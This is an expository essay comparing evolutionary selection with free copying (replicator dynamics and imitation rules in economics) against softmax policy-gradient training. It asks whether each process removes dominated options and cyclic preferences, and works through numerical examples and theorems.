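# How gradient-based training differs from selection with free copying

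## Two ways of improving behaviour, and the argument from selection to rationality

Selection with copying and gradient-based training are two procedures for improving behaviour against a numerical score. Selection works on a population. Variants that score well leave more copies than variants that score badly, so the typical member changes even if no single member does. Gradient-based training works on one system, usually a neural network, and changes it a little at a time. Biologists study selection in organisms and economists study it in firms, while engineers use gradient-based training to make nearly all large AI models, including the language models behind chatbots. The difference matters because of an old argument in economics that selection leaves behind agents that behave as if they were rational. Training also favours success, so one might expect the same of trained networks.

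### One round of each process

Suppose 100 delivery firms serve a town. Half use a northern road and earn 3 a day, and half use a southern road and earn 2. Next year's 100 firms copy their routes from this year's firms, which attract copiers in proportion to their earnings. The northern firms earned 150 in total and the southern firms 100, so the northern road's share of firms rises from 50 to 60 per cent, although nobody has compared the two roads. A second round raises it to about 69 per cent. Copying is free in this example, meaning that duplicating a whole variant takes almost no resources and introduces no errors. This is nearly true of a computer file, but rather far from true of a company's way of doing business.

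A neural network is a long calculation whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Large models have many billions of them. When the network's output is a choice, the network carries out a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each option in each situation. Here, an option's share means its probability under the policy. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the options are the possible next pieces of text. A reward is a number assigned to a choice or a sequence of choices. In training by reward, the training score is the average reward over the situations the network encounters. Other kinds of training score the network on how well it predicts examples.

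Now take a toy network with two parameters and a training score of 10. Raising the first parameter slightly would improve the score at a rate of 3 per unit, and raising the second would worsen it at a rate of 1 per unit. These two slopes together, (3, −1), form the gradient, which points in the direction of fastest improvement. A gradient step moves all parameters a short way in that direction:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × gradient

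With a step size of 0.01, the first parameter goes up by 0.03 and the second goes down by 0.01. If the slopes stay the same over this short distance, the score rises by 3 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.1, to about 10.1. The procedure then measures the slopes again at the new position and takes another step. Real networks have too many parameters to test one by one, so the software works backwards through the calculation to get all the slopes in a single pass. Measuring the score on all the data before every step would also take too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the data, drawing a new sample for each step. Single steps are noisy, but the errors tend to average out over many steps. The method is called "descent" because the score is usually written as an error, which training reduces.

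After the step there is still one network, and its earlier version is gone unless somebody saved it.

### The argument in economics

Textbook economics described firms as maximising profit, and critics objected that no firm knows enough to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, accepted the objection and took it further. Under uncertainty, each action has a range of possible profits, and the instruction to maximise profit does not determine whether a firm should choose a higher average with a wider spread or a lower average with a narrower one. Alchian therefore relied on selection by the market instead of choice by the firm. Firms that realise positive profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whether their results came from reasoning or accident.

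In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travellers set out from Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which one can confidently predict which road will still have traffic farther on, although no traveller had any foresight. The prediction is about the travellers as a group and need not hold for any one of them. Alchian made the same point about wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells an investigator that his workforce will stay as it is. Firms that happen to use less labour for their capital now have lower costs than other firms and a better chance of survival, so the average ratio of labour to capital falls anyway.

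Luck plays a large part in this account. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair plays until its two members are even again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's long survival therefore doesn't prove good judgement unless we know how many firms started.

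Besides being weeded out, firms copy what successful enterprises have in common. Alchian explained conventional mark-ups and orthodox accounting ratios as imitations of past success that had become rules. Some firms copy badly and find something better by mistake. In this scheme, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection.

Milton Friedman, in a 1953 essay on method, used the idea to defend the textbook assumption itself. He argued that habit or chance might determine what a firm does, but a firm whose behaviour happens to agree with informed maximisation will prosper and expand, while a firm whose behaviour does not will lose resources. Economists may then predict markets as if every firm maximised. As-if rationality in this sense is behaviour that fits rational choice even if the agent does not reason that way. A 2017 overview of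 evolutionary thinking about firms, *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, treats Friedman's version as the extreme form of the argument and Alchian's as much milder, since Alchian claimed only that survivors would be better than their actual competitors. Such survivors can still fall short of the best possible behaviour, which selection can favour only if some firm has tried it. Alchian insisted on this limit, writing that success emerges only from "the various actions actually tried".

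### What has to persist

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked what conditions would have to hold for selection to produce the behaviour of profit-maximising firms. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls building simple formal models of an industry for that work and finding that Friedman's conclusion depended on assumptions about several key issues that Friedman had not mentioned.

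For a comparison with trained networks, the assumption that matters most is about inheritance. Growth favours a behaviour only if whatever grows keeps that behaviour. Friedman allowed that chance might determine behaviour, as it would if each delivery firm tossed a coin every morning to choose its road. The firms that went north today would earn more and buy more vans. Tomorrow those vans would follow a fresh toss, and on average half of them would go south. The lucky firms would have grown, but the northern road's share would still be about 50 per cent.

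Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, hold that Darwinian reasoning applies to firms only where variation, inheritance and selection are all present. On their account, firms pass on habits and routines, and a firm's success or failure determines what happens to the routines inside it. They borrow four conditions for replication from the anthropologist Robert Aunger: the source helps to cause the copy, the copy resembles the source in the relevant respects, the information behind the resemblance comes from the source, and one thing becomes two or more. Habits meet these conditions indirectly. One person imitates another's behaviour and in time acquires a similar habit, though their brains need not be alike inside. A gradient step fails the fourth condition because it changes one network without producing a second. It still amounts to inheritance without duplication, because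 the parameters carry over and preserve what earlier steps achieved.

Duplication may be less essential to selection than it looks. Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, used simple simulations to argue that evolution by natural selection can occur among entities that neither reproduce nor inherit anything. Alchian's travellers are an example, since they don't copy each other and only those on the right road keep going. But each traveller has to stay on the same road, and this kind of selection can pick only from the roads that somebody took at the start.

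Even with persistence in place, the economic argument proves less than Friedman wanted it to. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, separated its claim that markets drive out firms that do not maximise profit from its claim that the remaining market looks like the one in the textbook. They modelled firms that can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. This is copying without an imitator, since a firm that grows this way uses its own methods on a larger scale. The first claim held under reasonable conditions. If two owners are equally patient, a profit-maximising firm with a consistently higher return drives out one that does not maximise.

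The second claim failed because firms change output as they grow, which changes prices and so the ranking of firms by profitability. In some of Blume and Easley's examples, the market cycles for ever as a result. Adding outside investors weakens the argument further. If all investors foresee correctly, badly run firms never receive money, so there are none for selection to remove. If investors disagree, those with mistaken expectations can grow richer and keep funding firms that do not maximise profit. Blume and Easley endorse an earlier warning by the economist Tjalling Koopmans that if selection is the reason for believing in profit maximisation, the theory should assume the selection process itself and derive maximisation only where it follows. The same advice applies to neural networks, with training in place of the market.

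### Dominated options and the money pump

"Rational" is a loose word, and a test of the argument needs a definite mark of irrational behaviour. Viossat (2015), in *Evolutionary dynamics and dominated strategies*, surveys a literature that uses strictly dominated options for this purpose and asks whether selection eliminates them. An option is strictly dominated if some other available option pays more whatever happens. Consider a shopkeeper with three ways of stocking the shop:

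| | Demand turns out high | Demand turns out low |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 5 | 2 |
| Plan Y | 4 | 1 |
| Plan Z | 7 | 0 |

Plan X strictly dominates plan Y. No belief about demand makes Y the better choice, so a shopkeeper who wants higher pay and picks Y is making a mistake. The choice between X and Z can't be settled from the table alone, because it depends on how likely high demand is and how much risk the shopkeeper will bear. Avoiding dominated options is therefore a weak standard of rationality.

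Coherence requires more, and concerns how preferences fit together. Coherent preferences have no cycles or similar conflicts, so one can describe them as maximising a utility function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no utility function fits, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

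Such an agent can also be exploited. Suppose it owns A and will pay one cent for any swap to something it prefers. A trader offers C for A, and the agent pays a cent and accepts. The trader then offers B for C, and then A for B, at a cent each. The agent now owns A again and is three cents poorer. After a hundred rounds it has lost three dollars and gained nothing. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

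The money pump can lead an agent with cyclic preferences to a dominated option. If we treat the whole series of trades as a single option, "swap three times" ends with A minus three cents and "never swap" ends with A, so swapping is strictly dominated. Selection against dominated options may still not remove cyclic preferences, for two reasons. First, the agent meets the trades one at a time, and if it looks ahead it may refuse the first swap while keeping its cyclic preferences. Second, the agent loses money only if someone offers it these trades, so a population in which nobody does puts no pressure on incoherent members.

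Coherence is not enough for survival either. A firm that consistently preferred to go bankrupt would have no cycle in its preferences for a money pump to exploit, but it would soon fail. Where selection works as Friedman hoped, the survivors behave as if they maximised the quantity that governs growth, which may not be what any of them wants.

### Whether the argument needs copying

Stated without firms and markets, the argument is that some behaviours score higher than others, and those that score well persist and increase their share. Copying is one way to increase a behaviour's share. Gradient training also favours higher scores and keeps its gains, which raises the question of whether the argument needs copying or only some process that favours higher scores. If such a process is enough, training should remove dominated options and exploitable cycles from networks for the same reason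 that competition removes them from markets. If the argument depends partly on copying, the expectation that trained networks will be coherent needs separate support.

Alchian came close to this question when he compared the market with a single firm that improves by trial and error. He likened such a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of its own rock but might have to climb down, or hop, to reach the top of the mound. Trial and error reaches the best position only if each trial is clearly a success or a failure and the path rises all the way. Alchian judged the evidence on both points overwhelmingly unfavourable. The economic system instead finds success by "a blanketing shotgun process" in which many firms try many things.

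Gradient training looks more like the grasshopper than the shotgun, but the comparison is imperfect. A network with billions of parameters can move in vastly more directions than an insect on a rock, and the random sampling of data adds noise to its steps, so it may be less likely to get stuck on a low peak than the comparison suggests. The difference in how bad habits are removed is harder to dismiss. In a market, a firm's bad habit can disappear when the firm does. A network in training has no competitor to replace it, and gradient steps remove a bad habit only if small changes to the parameters can do so while raising the score on the situations included in training.

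## Selection with copying: how imitation removes inferior options

The delivery firm example didn't specify which other firm a firm looks at before copying, or how much of that firm's behaviour it copies. Both matter, because one simple imitation rule eliminates every strictly dominated option, while under other rules that look just as reasonable, some dominated options survive indefinitely.

### From a rule of imitation to an equation

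Imitation can be modeled in a very large population where each member uses one of several options. A share x_i of the population uses option i, which currently earns a payoff u_i that may depend on what the other members do. From time to time, a member meets another at random and compares payoffs. If the other member earns more, the first switches to that member's option with a probability proportional to the difference. Otherwise, the first keeps its current option.

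Meetings in which a user of option j looks at a user of option i make up a fraction x_i x_j of the total. If i pays more than j, option i gains members from j at the rate x_i x_j (u_i − u_j). If i pays less, the traffic runs the other way, and i loses members at the rate x_i x_j (u_j − u_i). Either way, the net gain of i from j is x_i x_j (u_i − u_j). Adding this up over all the options j, whose shares sum to one, gives

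dx_i/dt = x_i (u_i − mean payoff)

This is the replicator equation. The left-hand side is the speed at which the share changes, with time in suitable units, and the mean payoff is the average over the whole population. Dividing that speed by the share gives the option's growth rate, which equals its payoff minus the mean. If half the firms use each road, and the payoffs are 3 on the northern road and 2 on the other, the mean is 2.5 and the northern share grows at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per unit of time. The yearly copying in the earlier example is a discrete version that also divides the payoff advantage by the mean, so the northern share rises by 0.25 / 2.5 = 0.1 in a year, from 50 to 60 per cent.

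In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, Schlag (1996) considered individuals who remember only the latest round and see the result of one other person. Schlag looked for rules that never lower a user's expected payoff, whatever the options pay. Such a rule can change behaviour only by copying the person observed. When two people observe each other, the difference between their chances of switching must be proportional to the difference between their payoffs. The best such rule is the one described above, in which people never copy someone who did worse and copy someone who did better with a probability proportional to the gap. Always copying whoever did better can lower the expected payoff when payoffs are random, because a narrow win counts as much as a large one. Proportional copying requires payoffs to lie within known limits, because a probability can't exceed one.

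Schlag also showed that a large population using the rule approximately follows the replicator equation, and that most members end up with the best option present at the start. The restriction to options present at the start is the same limit Alchian described.

Cruder rules lead to the same equation. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, list two. Under "imitation of success", a member copies whomever it meets with a probability that rises linearly with the other's payoff, regardless of its own. Under "imitation driven by dissatisfaction", the probability falls as the member's own payoff rises, regardless of the other's payoff. Some members then switch to worse options, but more switch to better ones, and the net flow between two options is still x_i x_j (u_i − u_j).

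### Why dominated options die out

Suppose option j pays less than option i whatever happens. Each option's growth rate is its own payoff minus the same mean, so the mean drops out when we compare them:

rate of change of ln(x_j / x_i) = u_j − u_i

If the gap in payoffs is always at least some positive number ε, the ratio of the dominated option's share to its dominator's share after time t is at most its starting value times e^(−εt).

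Of the shopkeeper's three plans, X pays exactly 1 more than Y whether demand is high or low. In a population of shops that imitate each other, the ratio of Y's share to X's therefore falls by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time, however demand moves, and after five units it is below 1 per cent of its starting value. Since X's share can never exceed one, Y's share goes to zero whatever happens to plan Z, even if Z drives out X. The ratio falls at the same rate however common X and Y are, which is not true when the same choice is learned by gradient training.

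Akin proved the extinction result for the replicator equation in 1980, and Nachbar extended it in 1990 to any process in which an option with a higher payoff always has a higher growth rate. Samuelson and Zhang broadened the results in 1992. *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (Viossat, 2011) brings this work together in one short proof, which follows the logarithms of shares as above. The proof covers both games between people and decisions against nature, such as the shopkeeper's. Growth need not be proportional to the payoff advantage. For instance, plan Y would still die out if growth rates followed the square root of payoffs.

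The ordering condition is sufficient but not necessary. In *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics*, Loginov (2019) studied members who copy another person whenever that person's latest result was better, however slightly. In one game, the first option pays 10 against another user of the same option and 0 otherwise, while the second option always pays 3. When 40 per cent use the first option, it earns 4 on average, yet its share falls because most of its users have just received 0 and copy anyone who received more. Growth rates therefore do not follow the order of average payoffs. Even so, Loginov proved that this rule removes every option that another single option strictly dominates.

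### Imitators who look at several people

In all these rules, a member looks at one person picked at random, so the chance that the member considers an option equals the share of members who use it. Mertikopoulos and Viossat regard this as a legacy of biology. The replicator equation began as a model of reproduction, in which an organism copies itself without meeting others, and theorists only later read it as a model of imitation. People who imitate may look at more than one person.

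Suppose a firm that reconsiders its route asks up to two firms at random, one after the other, until it finds one that uses the other road. If both use the same road as it does, it keeps its route. If it finds a user of the other road, it switches with a probability proportional to that road's payoff, as in imitation of success.

Let the worse road have share x and pay u_2, and let the better road pay u_1. A firm on the better road finds a user of the worse road at the first attempt with probability x, and at the second attempt with probability (1 − x)x, which makes x(2 − x) in all. A firm on the worse road finds a user of the better one with probability (1 − x) + x(1 − x) = (1 − x)(1 + x). The two flows are then

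from better to worse: (1 − x) · x(2 − x) · u_2

from worse to better: x · (1 − x)(1 + x) · u_1

They balance when

u_2 / u_1 = (1 + x) / (2 − x)

When x is near zero, the right-hand side is 1/2, so the worse road survives if its payoff is more than half the better road's. Its long-run share is 0.2 at a payoff ratio of 2/3, and 1/3 at a ratio of 0.8. The worse road gains users when its share is below the balancing share and loses them when it is above, so any mixed population ends up there. The southern road, with a payoff of 2 against the northern road's 3, would keep a fifth of the firms for ever, whereas with only one attempt it would lose them all.

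The second attempt changes the outcome because users of a common option are more likely to waste their first attempt on another user of the same option. The extra attempt therefore helps them switch more than it helps users of a rare option. If firms make up to m attempts, the worse option survives whenever it pays more than 1/m as much as the better one, so allowing more attempts lets even worse options survive.

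Mertikopoulos and Viossat give another rule that favours rare options. A member meets several people, lists each option they use once, and picks one from the list at random to consider. If one contact uses the first option, two use the second and two use the third, the member is equally likely to consider each option, even though only one of the five contacts uses the first.

Following the majority works in the opposite direction. Suppose a firm asks three others and considers only the road that most of them use, again switching with a probability proportional to what that road pays. If the worse road has share x, it has a majority among three random firms with probability x²(3 − 2x). At a share of 0.7 this is about 0.78, so a common option receives more attention than its share warrants. Working out the flows as before, the worse road gains users whenever

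u_2 · x(3 − 2x) > u_1 · (1 − x)(1 + 2x)

If the two roads had equal payoffs, the tipping point would be one half. If the worse road's payoff is nine-tenths of the better road's, the tipping point is about 55 per cent, and a population that starts with more than that share on the worse road ends up entirely on it. For the southern road, whose payoff is two-thirds of the northern road's, the tipping point is about 69 per cent. Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove more generally that if imitation favours common options, a slightly worse option that starts with a clear majority takes over completely.

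The survival of a dominated option need not be bad for the population. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so cooperation is dominated. But both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Mertikopoulos and Viossat note earlier findings that a bias towards conformity can sustain cooperation in this game.

Observing more people does not by itself stop inferior options from dying out. In Schlag's *Which one should I imitate?* (1996), each individual sees two others, and under the best rule for using both observations, options with higher payoffs still grow faster. The extinction result fails when the chance of considering an option differs systematically from its share of the population.

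### Imitators who compare payoffs, and options that come back

When there are only two options, these failures occur because members ignore their own payoffs. A firm on the northern road that checked its own earnings would never move to the southern road. If members switch only to an option with a higher current payoff than their own, nobody leaves the dominating option for the dominated one, and the dominated option dies out.

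With more options, users of some third option may keep joining the dominated one. This requires payoffs that never settle down, since members of a settled population who compare payoffs have no reason to move to a dominated option. The standard example is a game of rock, paper and scissors in which the payoff is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −2 for a loss. A loss subtracts more than a win adds, and under many rules of adjustment the population never settles, so each option in turn becomes common and then rare. Suppose a fourth option, Twin, does exactly what Scissors does but has a payoff lower by d. Scissors strictly dominates Twin, but both do well whenever Paper is common, so users of Paper who come across Twin have a good reason to switch to it. Users of Twin keep leaving for Scissors, but if the imitation rule favours rare options, the inflow from Paper can make up for that loss.

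Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that a dominated option can survive under a wide class of rules based on comparing payoffs. If the rule favours rare options, the dominated option can permanently keep a share close to one half in some games. If the rule favours common options, that share can be close to one. The proof uses an artificial game and very small disadvantages, but in their simulations the dominated option, Twin, also survived in rock-paper-scissors when members made up to four attempts to meet someone using a different option.

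Members of some populations can also adopt options that nobody currently uses, as when a firm looks at a map instead of at other firms. In *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2010) studied processes that meet four conditions: the process responds smoothly to payoffs and shares, growth correlates positively with payoff, the population rests only where nobody could gain by switching, and an absent option gains users if it would be the best one available. For every such process, there is a game in which a strictly dominated option survives from most starting points.

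Rare options have an advantage when members pick candidates from a complete list, because an option with almost no users attracts as many newcomers as an equally good option with thousands. The same number of newcomers is a larger percentage gain for a smaller group, so a rare, slightly worse option can grow proportionally faster than a common, slightly better one.

Hofbauer and Sandholm also measured how bad a surviving option can be. In the game above, with payoffs of 1, 0 and −2, they let members pick a candidate from the full list and switch at a rate equal to its advantage over their current option. Twin's share kept returning to at least 10 per cent when its disadvantage was at most 0.31, and to at least 5 per cent when it was at most 0.47. When members instead compared the candidate with the population average, the limits were 0.14 and 0.19. All four limits are sizeable compared with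 the payoff of 1 for a win.

A small amount of such searching is enough for an inferior option to survive. Hofbauer and Sandholm mixed nine parts of the replicator process with one part of picking from the list, in a version of the game with a loss of −1.1, and a slightly handicapped Twin survived. The extinction result is delicate because the replicator equation keeps the ratio of Twin's share to Scissors' share constant when the two are equally good. With no other force acting on the ratio, the slightest disadvantage for Twin sends the ratio to zero, but a slight push towards equal shares can cancel a slight disadvantage.

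How seriously should one take this? An obvious objection is that people who notice that an option is dominated will stop using it. Hofbauer and Sandholm agree, but reply that in large and complicated games people may not know all the payoffs or make all the comparisons needed to notice. Viossat offers an anecdote in their favour. Many French children play rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option, Well, which beats Rock and Scissors and loses to Paper. Rock is then never better than Well and sometimes worse. The children go on playing Rock anyway, and Viossat's third-year university students typically failed to see the problem until they wrote down the payoffs. (Rock is only weakly dominated, since it does as well as Well in some cases, so the theorems above do not strictly apply.)

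The size of the disadvantage therefore matters to the argument from selection. Imitation that departs a little from the simple rule still removes options that are much worse than their rivals, but it may not remove small, persistent mistakes.

### What the copy contains

In the cases so far, one option has dominated another. An option can also be inferior to a mixture of others, and selection may then depend on whether members can copy the mixture. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1992) gives an example with three options, A, B and C, that beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A win pays 2.35, a draw 1 and a loss 0. A fourth option, D, pays 1.1 against each of the three and 0 against itself, while A, B and C each earn 0.1 against D.

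Someone who picks A, B or C with equal probability earns on average (2.35 + 1 + 0) / 3, or about 1.12, against any of the three, and 0.1 against D. D earns less against every option, so it is never the best choice. However, none of the three earns more than D against every option, because each earns 0 against one of the others.

Dekel and Scotchmer model a population that reproduces in separate generations, where payoffs are numbers of offspring. If each child inherits one fixed option, the shares of A, B and C swing more and more widely until nearly everyone uses one or two of them. The average payoff is then between 1 and about 1.09, so D's share grows because it earns 1.1. Some other option would earn even more, but hardly anyone uses it at that point. D survives from every starting point that includes it, except those with exactly equal shares of A, B and C. If children can also inherit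 the habit of rolling a die to choose, and the population starts with the full range of such habits, D dies out.

Options that only a mixture dominates can survive when the steps between generations are large, because large steps penalise options whose payoffs vary. Samuelson and Zhang showed that the replicator equation removes these dominated options in continuous time. Viossat explains the difference by taking logarithms of payoffs, and adds that for any given game, the options are also removed if the steps are small enough.

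Dekel and Scotchmer's other example does not depend on the size of the steps. Half the population always plays D. The other half are optimisers, who inherit a rule instead of an option. They play whatever would have been best against the previous generation. They all make the same calculation, so they all play A in one generation, B in the next and then C. A D-player meets an optimiser half the time and earns 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55. An optimiser earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, which is also 0.55. If optimisers become more numerous, D-players meet them more often and earn more than the optimisers, which restores the balance. So selection does not favour people who calculate over people who repeat an option that is never best, at least when the calculation is this naive.

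### From dominance to coherence

An agent may avoid every dominated option and still have cyclic preferences. *The Selection of Preferences Through Imitation* (Cubitt and Sugden, 1998) examines whether imitation could produce such preferences, using a model in which people repeatedly face decisions against nature and revise their behaviour by imitation. The model contains no payoffs in the usual sense. Whether one person copies another depends only on the consequences the two have just experienced and how attractive one consequence looks compared with the other.

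Attractiveness of this kind can be circular. Suppose people back from the city envy those who went to the mountains, people back from the mountains envy those who went to the sea, and people back from the sea envy those who went to the city. If only two destinations are on offer, the population settles on the more attractive one. An observer who offered each pair separately would see the population choose the mountains over the city, the sea over the mountains and the city over the sea, and no utility function fits these choices.

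If all three destinations are available at once, the share of the population choosing each one cycles around one-third forever. Alós-Ferrer and Nermuth (2002), in *A Comment on "The Selection of Preferences Through Imitation"*, noticed that Cubitt and Sugden's process is the replicator equation for a zero-sum game. None of the destinations is dominated, so the extinction theorems don't imply that any of them will disappear.

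Alós-Ferrer and Nermuth also give a more favourable reading, in which people behave at each moment as if they were imitating higher payoffs. The "payoff" of an option is defined by how attractive it looks beside the current average behaviour, and these payoffs rank all the options without a cycle. If the process settles, so does the ranking, which can then be called a stable and coherent preference. If the shares keep cycling, the ranking cycles with them, and it is hard to see what the population is maximising. When each option instead has a fixed payoff that does not depend on the alternative beside it, imitation picks the option with the higher payoff from every pair. The choices then fit a single ranking, and the population's coherence comes from the payoffs.

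Even with fixed payoffs, selection has to act on combinations of choices to remove incoherence, because incoherence is a property of several choices taken together. Whether it does so depends on what people copy. Suppose workshops earn 2 if they use metric drawings with metric tools, 1 if they use inch drawings with inch tools, and nothing if they mix the two. Nine in ten use inches throughout, and the rest use metric throughout. If newcomers copy whole workshops, the metric ones spread because they earn twice as much. If newcomers copy drawings from one workshop and tools from another, metric drawings are paired with metric tools only a tenth of the time and earn 0.2 on average, while inch drawings earn 0.9. The metric system then dies out, although the all-metric plan strictly dominates the all-inch plan.

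Copying preferences piece by piece can create incoherence even when everyone being copied is coherent. Suppose three people rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A newcomer who follows the majority on each pair will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because two of the three people hold each of these preferences. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with an imitator in place of an electorate. A newcomer who copied one person's entire ranking would have coherent preferences.

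Copying whole plans still won't eliminate incoherent preferences if nobody runs the money pump, because traders with those preferences then lose no money. Suppose traders earn 100 cents a day, and a money pump takes three cents a day from those with cyclic preferences. Under the replicator equation, the cyclic traders disappear, but this takes a hundred times as long if the exploiter comes only one day in a hundred. If traders instead imitate by making up to two attempts to meet someone different, the cyclic traders persist even when they lose three cents every day. Their payoff ratio is 0.97, and the balance formula then gives them a long-run share of about 48 per cent.

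## The gradient step compared with the copying step

Under the replicator equation, a better option gains on a worse one at a speed that depends only on the gap between their payoffs. Under gradient training, the speed also depends on how often the learner already picks each option. The simplest case is a single repeated choice with a separate parameter for each option. In real networks, many behaviours depend on the same parameters, but the differences below appear even without that complication.

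### One choice under two rules

Each option i has a number y_i, its logit. To turn logits into shares, the policy takes the exponential of each one and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, Z:

x_i = e^(y_i) / Z

Engineers call this function softmax. Raising one logit by a small amount d raises that option's share by x_i (1 − x_i) d and lowers every other share x_j by x_i x_j d. Adding up the effects on the mean payoff gives the slope for that logit, and following the slopes uphill gives the softmax policy gradient:

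dy_i/dt = x_i (u_i − mean payoff)

The replicator equation also has a version in logits. It makes the logarithm of a share grow at a rate equal to the option's payoff advantage, and that logarithm differs from the logit only by an amount common to all the options. So copying amounts to

dy_i/dt = u_i − mean payoff

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compared the two rules and traced several weaknesses of the gradient to the extra factor x_i. The factor appears because the training score averages over the learner's own choices, so an option the learner seldom picks has little effect on the score.

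### A worse option can gain on a better one

Suppose three options pay 1, 0.9 and 0, and have shares of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean payoff is 0.64.

| Option | Payoff | Share | Change in logit, copying | Change in logit, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.036 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.156 |
| Third | 0 | 0.3 | −0.64 | −0.192 |

Under copying, the first option's logit rises at a rate 0.1 higher than the second's, whatever the shares are. Under the gradient, the second option's logit rises more than four times as fast as the first's, because the second option is six times as common, which outweighs its being slightly worse.

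If we follow the gradient from this starting point, the second option goes from 6 times as common as the first to about 17 times, and the first option's share falls from 10 per cent to about 5.5 per cent, even though it is the best option. Nearly all the probability that the third option loses goes to the second. Once the third has almost gone, the mean payoff is close to 0.9, the second option has hardly any advantage left, and the first option's share begins to rise. The first overtakes the second after about 230 units of time, compared with 18 under copying.

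A higher payoff therefore doesn't guarantee a higher growth rate, so most of the extinction theorems for imitation don't apply to gradient training, even for a single choice.

### The last few per cent

With only two options, the gradient never moves in the wrong direction, but its timing is very different. Let the options pay 1 and 0.9, and let the better one start with a share of 10 per cent. Its share x grows at a rate of 0.1 x(1 − x) under copying and 0.2 x²(1 − x)² under the gradient. Solving both equations gives these times:

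| Better option's share reaches | Copying | Gradient | Gradient, sped up to match at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44 | 133 | 44 |
| 99% | 68 | 607 | 201 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 5,130 | 1,697 |

The units of time are arbitrary, since a larger step size speeds up the gradient and more frequent imitation speeds up copying. The last column therefore triples the gradient's speed so that both processes reach 90 per cent together. Even with the speeds matched in this way, the worse option's share falls exponentially under copying, with each further tenfold cut taking about 23 units. Under the gradient, each tenfold cut takes about ten times as long as the one before, and in the long run the share falls only in proportion to one over the elapsed time.

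The gradient is also much slower than copying at the start, as it is at the end. The better option takes 47 units to rise from 0.1 to 10 per cent under copying and about 5,000 under the gradient at its original speed. With the gradient, a good behaviour that the learner almost never tries can therefore stay rare for most of a training run, and a bad behaviour that has become rare can remain at a low level for just as long.

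### Dominated options still die out

Slow as it is, the gradient does eventually remove dominated options when every option has its own logit. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove this for fixed rewards, and note that part of their result also follows from earlier work on softmax gradients. Their proof replaces each logit with v_i = e^(−y_i), a number that is large when the logit is low. Since v_i times x_i equals 1/Z, the awkward factor x_i disappears:

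dv_i/dt = −(u_i − mean payoff) / Z

Subtracting one such equation from another removes the mean as well:

rate of change of (v_j − v_i) = (u_i − u_j) / Z

If i pays more than j, the gap v_j − v_i keeps growing. It grows without limit if the sum of 1/Z over time is infinite.

Fixed rewards are a narrow case, since dominance is about payoffs that vary. The argument extends to changing payoffs, although Barzdukas and colleagues' paper doesn't include this extension. Suppose all payoffs stay within fixed limits and i's payoff always exceeds j's by at least ε, for some positive ε. The changes in the logits, x_i (u_i − mean payoff), always add up to zero, so the sum of the logits stays constant, and so does the product of all the v's.

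If the total of 1/Z over unlimited time were finite, every v would stay below some ceiling, because each v changes no faster than the range of payoffs divided by Z. No v could approach zero, because the others could not grow enough to keep the product constant. Since Z is the sum of the 1/v's, Z would also stay below some ceiling, and 1/Z would stay above some positive number. The total of 1/Z would then be infinite, which contradicts the assumption that it is finite.

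So the total is infinite, and v_j grows without limit. The share of option j is 1/(v_j Z). Because the sum of the logits is constant, Z is never less than its value when all the logits are equal, so the share goes to zero. The shopkeeper's plan Y always pays 1 less than plan X, so under the gradient its share goes to zero however demand changes.

The proof gives no useful limit on how long training could take, and it assumes exact slopes and very small steps. A training run usually has to estimate the slopes from sampled choices. If an option has a probability of one in a million, a run of ten thousand choices will almost certainly not include it, and so will provide no direct evidence about its reward.

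The two rules also treat equally good options differently. Copying preserves the ratio between their shares, but Barzdukas and colleagues show that under the gradient the more common one pulls further ahead as long as worse options remain. They leave open how far this goes, but for fixed rewards the answer follows from the constant product. The v's of the worse options grow without limit, so the smallest v among the best options must go to zero. The v's of equally good options differ by constant amounts, so any larger v among them stays above zero. Whichever of the best options started with the largest share therefore ends up with all the probability, unless there was an exact tie at the start. Gradient training on a fixed reward can thus settle on one of several equally good habits only because the learner already favoured it.

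### When the better option changes

Slow removal does little harm if payoffs stay the same, because a rare bad option barely lowers the average payoff. Slowness matters more if payoffs change and the learner has to return to an option it has nearly abandoned.

Hennes and colleagues tested this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The learner wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. The opponent was scripted to play heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. After every round, the learner saw what each option would have earned, so it never had to experiment. They measured regret, which is how far the learner's expected total fell short of the total for the best single option. Here the best option was tails, which would have earned an average of 0.2 a round if played every time.

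One learner used the softmax policy gradient and the other used Hedge, a standard algorithm that adds each option's payoff, times a step size, to its logit. This update is the copying rule in discrete steps. Hedge's regret stayed nearly constant as the game got longer, while the gradient's grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even when the experimenters tuned its step size separately for each length of game.

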